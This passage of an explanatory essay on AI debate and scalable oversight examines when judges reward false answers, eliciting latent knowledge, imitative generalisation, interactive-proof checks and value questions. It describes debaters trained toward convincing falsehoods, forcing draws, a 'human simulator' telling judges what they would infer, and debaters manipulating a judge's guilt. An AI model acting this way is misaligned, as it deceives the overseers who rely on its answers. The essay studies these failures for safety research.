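A developer who still has the data can test the whole model on past projects with known outcomes. A good score gives the judge a reason to trust the model's predictions about similar projects, even without an explanation. But nobody can compute such a score for Klingon translations, because there are no correct ones to compare them with.

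### Withheld assent and rewarded falsehoods

A judge who can't follow the case for the true answer might accept neither answer. Debate is less useful in that case, but neither debater is rewarded for a falsehood. The judge might instead prefer a false answer that is easier to follow. Suppose the meaning of "qapla" depends in a complicated way on the ranks of the speaker and listener, but Bob says it just means "victory" and quotes four sentences that fit. If judges find Bob more convincing, training teaches both debaters to give his answer.

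The outcome depends partly on which answers the rules allow. Irving and colleagues let a debater answer that a question is too hard to settle. The invented figures below give Alice's chance of winning when the judge can't follow the argument for the true answer.

| Alice's answer | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer | Bob says "too hard to settle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 40% | 20% |
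| False | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| "Too hard to settle" | 80% | 70% | 50% |

If debaters can give only the true or the false answer, as when an experiment assigns the sides, each does better with the false one, whatever the other says. If they can also say "too hard to settle", that becomes the best answer for both. The trained system then reports less than it knows, but nothing false. This works only if judges prefer "too hard to settle" to the false answer. If they chose Bob's neat explanation over it 55 per cent of the time, both debaters would go back to the false answer.

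The rules could also let the judge answer "undecided" and split the reward equally, but this alone doesn't protect against falsehoods. Suppose the judge accepts the true answer in 20 per cent of debates, the false one in 30 per cent and neither in the rest. The debater with the true answer earns 0.45 on average and the other earns 0.55, so training still favours the false answer. If the judge is always undecided, both debaters earn 0.5 whatever they say, so the verdicts don't train them towards either answer. The system's answer then depends on the rest of its training, and a developer should not treat it as approved by a judge.

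Draws also give a losing debater a reason to make the debate impossible to follow. Barnes told Filan that she worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as much as about them winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable. She proposed deducting a small part of a debater's score each time they choose which alleged mistake to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains the points by exposing it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points and finds nothing. But on the translation question, an honest debater could give up points to reach the right sentence and still not regain them, because the judge can't read it.

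*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes simulations showing that a judge can stop favouring the truth when the questions get harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged its answers and accepted or rejected them. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's correct initial answers unchanged and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones.

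The reversal on the harder test could be chance, and Sonnet had no opponent to point out its mistakes. Still, rewards based on those verdicts would not clearly have favoured correct answers. With a different pair of models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73 per cent of correct initial answers and 37 per cent of wrong ones were accepted on the same test, so the result depends on the models as well as the questions.

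It also matters who loses when neither debater can show anything. In prover-estimator debate, Alice then earns little or nothing, so the protocol tends towards not accepting her claim. But if people think it obvious that "qapla" means "victory", she can profit from saying so.

### What the first debater has to know

To win with a true answer in prover-estimator debate, Alice must also know how to answer the claims in her own argument. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving calls this condition A-provability and lists it alongside stability and compactness, which requires that the argument not be too long.

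Without A-provability, one could always meet the stability condition by rewriting the question as a polynomial, much as the theorem about single provers does. The polynomial's values at a vast number of points would then provide plenty of independent evidence about the answer. But most of those points don't correspond to anything Alice knows, and computing the values could be far beyond her ability.

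A successful argument in the translation example needs claims that Alice can answer, that the judge can check and that bear on the meaning of the word, and such claims can be hard to find. Alice can answer claims about what other Klingon words mean, but the judge can't check them. She may not know how often "qapla" follows a certain word, though the judge can check that.

Irving adds that Bob must know what Alice knows. If they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. The judge, however, still knows less than either debater.

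Barnes told Filan in 2021 that debate would need "another piece" to get at all of a model's knowledge. She thinks this is true even of the protocol she hopes for, which could tell when debaters would be able to find any flaw, because models might still know things they can't support with an argument people can understand.

She wanted all of it so that a developer could ask whether a plan was deceptive and get a true answer. She was less sure that safety strictly requires this. It may be enough to know the things that matter for a particular decision, but a developer would still have to know that nothing important was missing.

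### Latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. They called it eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

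The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer whenever the judge would infer the truth, so the verdict rewards them equally. When the judge would infer something false, the verdict rewards the human simulator. Debate can make such cases rarer by bringing out evidence that the judge would have missed, but only if the judge can understand that evidence.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem appears to apply to debate as long as the reward depends only on what the debaters write. But it rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so such training could still produce honest agents most of the time.

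*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that the developer vary the quality of the oversight during training and tell the model how good that oversight is. After training, the developer asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator better than any used in training.

### Teaching the judge

Models may be able to explain more of their knowledge if they are trained to. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may discard their reasoning after using it because they have had little need to keep it. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly, so a model might learn to reason in ways that it can later explain. This could help more with new conclusions than with intuitions the model acquired before debate training.

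A debater could also break the knowledge into pieces that the judge can learn. Suppose the Klingon texts include a merchant's accounts. Alice could first teach the judge the numerals, which the judge can check without knowing any other Klingon words by seeing whether the sums add up. She could then use the accounts to explain the words for goods and payment. This may not be enough to teach the judge a word like "qapla", whose meaning depends on how people use it in conversation.

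Teaching takes time, but the judge can reuse what they learn. If 40 hours of lessons help with 500 verdicts, they add about five minutes to each. A more serious problem is that both debaters are rewarded for winning, so each has an incentive to teach a version of the language that favours its own answer. The judge needs a way to test the lessons. For example, a judge who has learned real Klingon should be better at predicting the next word in an unfamiliar Klingon text.

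### Judging hypotheses instead of answers

Barnes told Filan that changing the rules of debate wouldn't be enough to deal with knowledge that rests on past success, and pointed to an idea of Christiano's called imitative generalisation. In this method, people judge a written body of hypotheses, such as a Klingon dictionary with notes on grammar, instead of judging each answer:

1. A model proposes a body of hypotheses, z.
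2. People say how plausible z is before looking at how well it fits the data.
3. People use z to predict data with known answers, such as the next word in a Klingon text.
4. The developer searches for the z with the best combined score for plausibility and prediction.
5. People use the winning z to answer new questions, and a second model learns to imitate their answers.

Other models would learn to predict most of these human judgments, because people couldn't make them all themselves. The combined score is:

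score(z) = log P(z) + the sum of log P(y given x and z) over all known examples

P(z) is how plausible people find the hypotheses z. P(y given x and z) is the probability that someone using those hypotheses would assign to y, the known answer to question x.

In a standard example, all the labelled photographs of huskies show them standing on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. Two hypotheses fit the labelled photographs equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with a white lower half shows a husky". People find the first far more plausible, so it wins and correctly identifies the huskies on grass.

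People's judgment matters most when the data can't separate the hypotheses. Suppose people consider the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. If the pixel rule gave the correct label a probability 0.7 per cent higher than the description did on each of 1,000 photographs, it would still score higher overall, because 1.007 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 1,070. So the method can't rely on plausibility to reject a bad rule that fits the known data slightly better.

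People would judge each Klingon dictionary by whether it looked sensible and whether it helped them predict Klingon text. They would then use the winning dictionary to translate "qapla", without a separate debate about the word. But a dictionary could help with prediction and still mislead about meaning, so people would need good standards for what a sensible dictionary looks like. Preferring dictionaries that mostly just explain terms might be enough.

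The main difficulty is writing the hypotheses down. A text containing everything a large model knows could be too long for anyone to read. The hypotheses could instead include a neural network with notes on what each part does, but the notes might be wrong. For example, a part labelled "husky" might respond to snow. A comment on *notes on learning the prior* considers restricting a model to a knowledge base that people can interpret, but only if something like eliciting latent knowledge works, and that condition brings back much of the original problem.

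Debate could still help people use the result. Debaters could point a judge to the relevant entries in a huge dictionary and dispute each other's readings. Without such a dictionary, a debate might have to go back through all the training data whenever a question depended on it. Nobody has yet turned imitative generalisation into a working algorithm for this purpose.

### Checking without understanding

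A judge may not need to learn what a model knows if the model's claim comes with a good test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out when a person can accept a claim without knowing how the model reached it. The person asks questions and runs checks instead of hearing from an opposing debater. They reject the claim if a check fails and accept it once enough have passed.

The guarantees require the following:

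- The claim is definitely true or false and doesn't change during the review.
- A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, whatever the model says.
- The person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, even if the model tries to make this difficult.
- An honest model with a true claim gives an adequate reply with probability at least a.
- The person has time for enough checks.

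A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c × (1 − q). Explanations can help the person decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

Checking a matrix multiplication is one case where this works. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose a model multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). It gives the result C, with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9), but the last number should be 8.

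The person picks a random column of 0s and 1s, such as (0, 1). Multiplying it by B gives (0, 2), and multiplying that by A gives (4, 8). Multiplying the same column by C gives (4, 9), so C fails the check. The column (1, 1) also exposes the mistake, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't. So this wrong result passes half the time, and a theorem guarantees that no wrong result of any size passes more often.

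For 20-by-20 matrices, the researchers assume that the person and the model each do their part of a check correctly about 99 per cent of the time. They want at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a wrong result and at most a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a right one. Five checks meet both targets, since a wrong result passes all five at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a right one passes at least 91 per cent of the time. Four checks could let too many wrong results pass, and six could reject too many right ones.

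Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact test, but the researchers assume that a person would get this longer task wrong up to 6.2 per cent of the time, which misses the first target. If they halve the mental load they assume for direct multiplication, it meets both targets. The advantage of small checks therefore depends on how people actually perform.

The method can also fail on a claim that anyone can understand. The researchers consider a ten-session conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If a reviewer performs each check correctly 90 per cent of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 checks to meet the 5 per cent target. A reviewer with time for only 20 checks would reject every schedule, including those without conflicts.

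A rejection here may mean only that the reviewer ran out of time, so the paper suggests telling users the reason for each rejection. A developer who used these verdicts for training would also have to separate rejections for lack of time from other rejections, because penalising them all would teach a model to avoid true claims that are hard to test.

In the matrix example, the person understands what the model claims and why a wrong result would probably fail the check. Only the model's method is hidden. Nobody knows of a comparable test that would expose a wrong translation of "qapla" with a fixed probability. The researchers say that their protocol doesn't elicit latent knowledge, and that nobody has tested whether people can reliably perform the checks it proposes.

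## Questions of value, where the judge may be the only standard

A judge who accepts the wrong translation of "qapla" has made a mistake, because the word's meaning doesn't depend on the judge. But the judge may be the only standard for questions about what they want or what ought to be done. If a traveller knows all the facts about Bali and Alaska, hears the best case for each and still prefers Bali, it is hard to see what could make that preference wrong.

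That preference is the traveller's reflected verdict. On one view, the correct answer to a question of value simply is the reflected verdict, so training succeeds if the debaters converge to it. On another, people can be wrong about values as well as facts, so debaters who converge to a mistaken judge's verdict learn to give wrong answers.

### If the judge is the standard

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. Under this definition, there is no further standard by which a verdict reached after reflection could be wrong. The theorems about doubly-efficient debate define a correct answer as the one human judgment would produce. That is a simplification for questions of fact, but it could be literally true for questions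 about a person's own values.

Suppose a critic thinks the traveller is wrong to choose Bali because long flights harm the climate. If this reason would change the traveller's mind, the traveller hadn't yet reflected enough, and a good debater for Alaska would have mentioned the climate harm. If the traveller understands the reason and still prefers Bali, the critic has to explain what makes their own values correct, beyond the fact that they hold them. The judge can hear any objection that someone can put into words, which is probably the best argument for treating the judge as the standard.

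There is also a practical reason to use people's judgments as the standard. Irving and Askell distinguish what people consider good from what is good in some objective and universal sense. Philosophers dispute whether the objective sense exists, but even if it does, we can only train an AI on people's judgments for now.

Some answers may be correct only within a community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. The right amount might be at least half in one community and something else in another. A researcher could learn the right amount for a community by asking earlier players how much a person should return, but not by asking how much most people do return.

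We can treat the judge as the standard without accepting every verdict. A traveller who chooses Bali because nobody mentioned a backlog at the passport office hasn't reached a considered verdict. Most questions of value depend on facts like this, so a debate about them can go wrong in all the ways a factual debate can.

### If judges can be wrong about values

A judge might know all the facts, reason consistently and conclude that the suffering of some group of people doesn't matter. If the reflected verdict is the standard, a system that learns to ignore that suffering has learned the right answer, though most people would say the judge is wrong.

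History gives them some support. Aristotle knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery was unjust, and he defended it anyway. He may not have heard the best arguments against it, but nobody knows whether they would have convinced him. If slavery was wrong only because those arguments would have convinced its defenders, then its wrongness depended on how open to persuasion they were.

Evolution offers another reason to doubt the judge's values. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, such as caring more about relatives than strangers, and it would have done so whether or not those attitudes were morally correct. Reflection starts from the same attitudes, so it might make them consistent without correcting them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* separates the technical problem of making AI systems follow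 a set of values from the normative problem of which values to choose. It questions the assumption, often made in technical proposals, that the answer is human preferences. But the evolutionary argument casts as much doubt on the critic's values as on the judge's, so it doesn't provide a better standard.

Irving and colleagues also assumed that judges could be wrong. They noted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may not let go of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce or amplify the bias.

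Researchers can run such tests without knowing the right answer to every question. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. They randomly gave each one a name that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. In a new version, two debaters could argue over whether to call each candidate back. An argument that relied on the name might look so obviously racist that it deterred some judges from discriminating. Researchers wouldn't need to know which candidates deserve a call, since most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. But this tests only values that are already widely shared, and people who know they are in an experiment may judge differently from real employers.

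It is hard to think of a better authority than the judge on a choice that mainly affects the judge, such as a holiday, but the judge's satisfaction isn't enough when other people bear the consequences, as in hiring. Many of the decisions people might want to hand to advanced AI systems, such as those about public policy, also have consequences for other people.

### What people say, want and would want

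In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who co-wrote two of the experiments with hidden stories, objects to a common argument that debate makes a system truthful and that truthfulness is enough for alignment, because people can ask a truthful system what the right thing to do is. Michael calls this a motte and bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the system will truthfully answer questions such as what someone ought to do, while the modest one is that scalable oversight converges to whatever "a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful human" would conclude.

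Michael doesn't accept the bold claim, because he thinks nobody has a training signal for it. An engineer who studies a bridge for long enough can find out whether it will stand, but could study a stranger's career for just as long without learning what the stranger wants from life. Calling both conclusions the truth overstates what debate can establish. Even the modest claim is a hope, because it requires that debaters can't win by hiding flaws or exploiting the judge's errors.

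He describes two gaps. The specification gap is the difference between what people say and what they want. Suppose a traveller asks an AI for the cheapest flight to Bali, and it books one with three stops and an overnight wait in an airport. Someone else then judges a debate about whether the AI did as it was told. The debater defending the booking wins because the flight was the cheapest, even though the traveller would happily have paid a little more for a direct flight.

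Making the traveller the judge would help but create other problems. Debaters need to know what the judge cares about to choose relevant arguments. Jet lag may matter a great deal to one traveller and not at all to another, so Michael concludes that no single debater can serve everyone. Training also needs a model to predict most of the verdicts. People can agree on reasonable standards for judging factual claims, so one model could apply them to every factual debate. For preferences, the model would have to represent many different people, and it might fail on someone unlike those it learned from. Describing each person to the model may not solve this, since profiles didn't help GPT-4o imitate the judges in the COVID-19 study.

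The idealisation gap is the difference between what people want and what they would want on reflection. The traveller may want a beach holiday now but, on reflection, prefer to visit a sick sister. Michael considers this gap the biggest problem, because people often misjudge what they want and can be manipulated. The ideal judge would be the traveller after perfect reflection, but no such person exists.

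A debate can narrow this gap, since a debater could mention the sister. But that debater gets the same reward for helping the traveller think clearly as for playing on the traveller's guilt. Michael relies on the opposing debater to point out manipulation, and on judges to reject arguments from anyone clearly acting in bad faith.

He proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching. In ordinary sandwiching, researchers test whether a non-expert with AI help can match an expert, as in the experiments with hidden stories. Michael's version uses the same person before and after reflection:

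1. A person who has thought only about their immediate preferences writes down what they want from an AI.
2. Another AI helps the person work out what they really want and how to express it.
3. The person revises the instructions.
4. Researchers use scalable oversight to train an AI to follow the revised instructions.
5. The person looks back and says whether the new instructions are better than the old ones.

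The experiment succeeds if the person later sees that they were mistaken at the start. When an audience member asked how anyone would know that the new instructions were better, Michael accepted that an AI might manipulate someone into thinking they were. He replied that anyone who thinks the problem can be solved has to believe that people are sometimes right when they say their new instructions are better. Researchers would need to find out when people are right about this and design the reflection to avoid the cases where they are wrong. That would require deciding which ways of changing someone's preferences are legitimate, which is itself a question of value.

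### Two orders, two settled answers

The verdict a judge would reach on reflection can serve as the standard only if such a verdict exists. Suppose a charity has promised to build a clinic in a village, where it would save 10 lives. The charity then learns that the same money would save 30 lives elsewhere, and it can't afford both. The judge believes that promises people rely on should be kept and that money should be spent where it saves the most lives, but has never noticed that these principles can conflict.

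Alice argues that the charity should keep its promise of a clinic because the villagers turned down another charity's offer on the strength of it. She concludes that saving the most lives can't always come first. Bob argues that the charity should spend the money elsewhere, where it would save 30 lives instead of ten. He thinks money should go where it saves the most lives, so keeping promises can't always come first.

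In both arguments, the facts are correct, the conclusion follows, and the judge initially accepts the principle involved. Suppose the judge accepts any argument of this kind and then adds an exception to the principle behind the opposing argument, so that the two principles no longer conflict.

| | Alice speaks first | Bob speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| After the first argument | Save the most lives, unless that breaks a promise | Keep promises, unless breaking one saves more lives |
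| After the second argument | No change, because the exception defeats Bob's argument | No change, because the exception defeats Alice's argument |
| Settled verdict | Build the clinic | Spend the money elsewhere |

Hearing either argument again does not change the judge's mind. In either order, the judge has heard the whole debate and ends with consistent values. If the judge's verdict after reflection is the standard, the question has two correct answers. If there is a fact about what the charity should do, at least one order leads the judge to a false answer, even though neither debater said anything untrue about the lives or the promise.

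A more patient judge would hear both sides before changing anything, and weigh the promise against the 20 extra lives. The order of the arguments then doesn't matter if the judge already knows how much a promise is worth. But moral arguments often try to change how much the listener values something, and whether they succeed may depend on what the listener has already accepted.

Michael's test doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes, because after either one the judge would see the original principles as confused. Irving and Askell think it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium, which assumes unlimited knowledge and time, is well defined for real people. They cite Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If each person did contain such a being, that person should reach the same values regardless of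 the order of the arguments.

Training wouldn't settle the question either. If the speaking order is random, each answer wins half of the contested debates. A debater also wins half the time by agreeing with the opponent, so neither answer earns more reward. The trained system's answer would come from whatever it had learned before the debate training.

Irving and colleagues suggest dealing with any advantage from speaking first by holding two debates with the order swapped and having the judge decide who did better overall. This wouldn't work with the charity's judge, who has already added an exception to one of the principles by the end of the first debate and so would reach the same verdict in the second. Using two judges with the same starting values, or resetting a model judge between debates, would reveal the problem by producing different verdicts, but would not show which answer to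 prefer.

The debaters could instead say that the question has no settled answer. In the holiday debate, Irving and colleagues would let Alice argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat this argument, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements between people and cultures to survive any amount of reflection. They would count an AI as aligned if it recognised such disagreements and either left the decision to people or chose an action that was reasonable whoever was right. They think waiting is usually safe, although a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. The charity is in a similar position, because people will die in both places while it waits.

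Debaters would also have far more than two arguments to choose from. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that even a correct verdict doesn't determine which true arguments the debaters use or what else those arguments convey.

### Whether philosophy can be a separate problem

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who objected to Irving's limit ε on human error, has a broader worry about philosophy. His 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as a slow but general way of dealing with unfamiliar questions, such as whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. People can sometimes notice that a question is new to them, feel confused and reason their way to a principled answer. Dai writes that machine-learning systems instead extrapolate in an essentially random way.

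Dai raised this in 2025 in the discussion of UK AISI's safety case. He thinks human philosophy is path dependent, so where people end up depends on the route they took, as with the charity's judge. He also thinks people accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. His example is Western philosophy, which split into analytic and continental traditions, and even analytic philosophers disagree strongly and rarely persuade one another. He hopes that people left to themselves still make progress over time, but he thinks the process probably can't withstand much outside pressure. Debate training would add a lot of pressure, because it searches for whatever arguments move the judge.

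Irving also doubted that formal theories could replace this slow process. He gave two examples of flawed theories: decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting from data. He still counted both as successes that are useful within a limited range. He thought these problems were less likely to cause serious trouble than Dai did, though he didn't consider the chance small. He wanted developers to recognise when the philosophy had failed and still get useful work from AI on other questions.

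Another participant, who defended the institute's approach, separated two kinds of question. Some have a true answer that takes a great deal of work to find. Debate may struggle with these, but it should run into the same difficulty sooner on technical subjects, so a solution needn't be specific to philosophy. Others have no true answer, and people have to test their intuitions against each other to discover what they want. The participant put ethics and decision theory in the second group. They sympathized with Dai's fear that people could solve the technical problem, choose the wrong way to deliberate about morality and lose most of the value of the future, but they considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

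They still disagree about which questions have true answers. The participant thought a central puzzle in decision theory comes down to choosing one's starting assumptions, which is a matter of moral deliberation. Irving applied his comparison with Newtonian physics to decision theory, where older theories fail in some cases and several replacements compete. The reply was that decision theory is far more confusing than that.

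They also disagree about how much has to be solved. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai wrote that the world seems to need a breakthrough in understanding the right way to deliberate about values, one so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. He added that people partly use moral positions to compete for status, which makes the problem hard even to discuss. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether a good future requires such agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, people could keep disagreeing about values without any one group's judges deciding for everyone.

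When debates stick to facts, whether a debate reproduces its judge's conclusions is a technical question, and people can decide by other means what to do with the answers. But a debate about values is itself a way of deliberating about them. A developer who trains a system on such debates has already chosen a way to deliberate, including the time limit, speaking order and judges.

UK AISI's safety case avoids this by excluding questions that involve value judgments. The exclusion may be hard to maintain, because one copy of the system would also help developers decide which research to prioritise. Whether to work first on a rare catastrophe or a common but minor harm depends partly on how bad each would be, which no experiment can measure.
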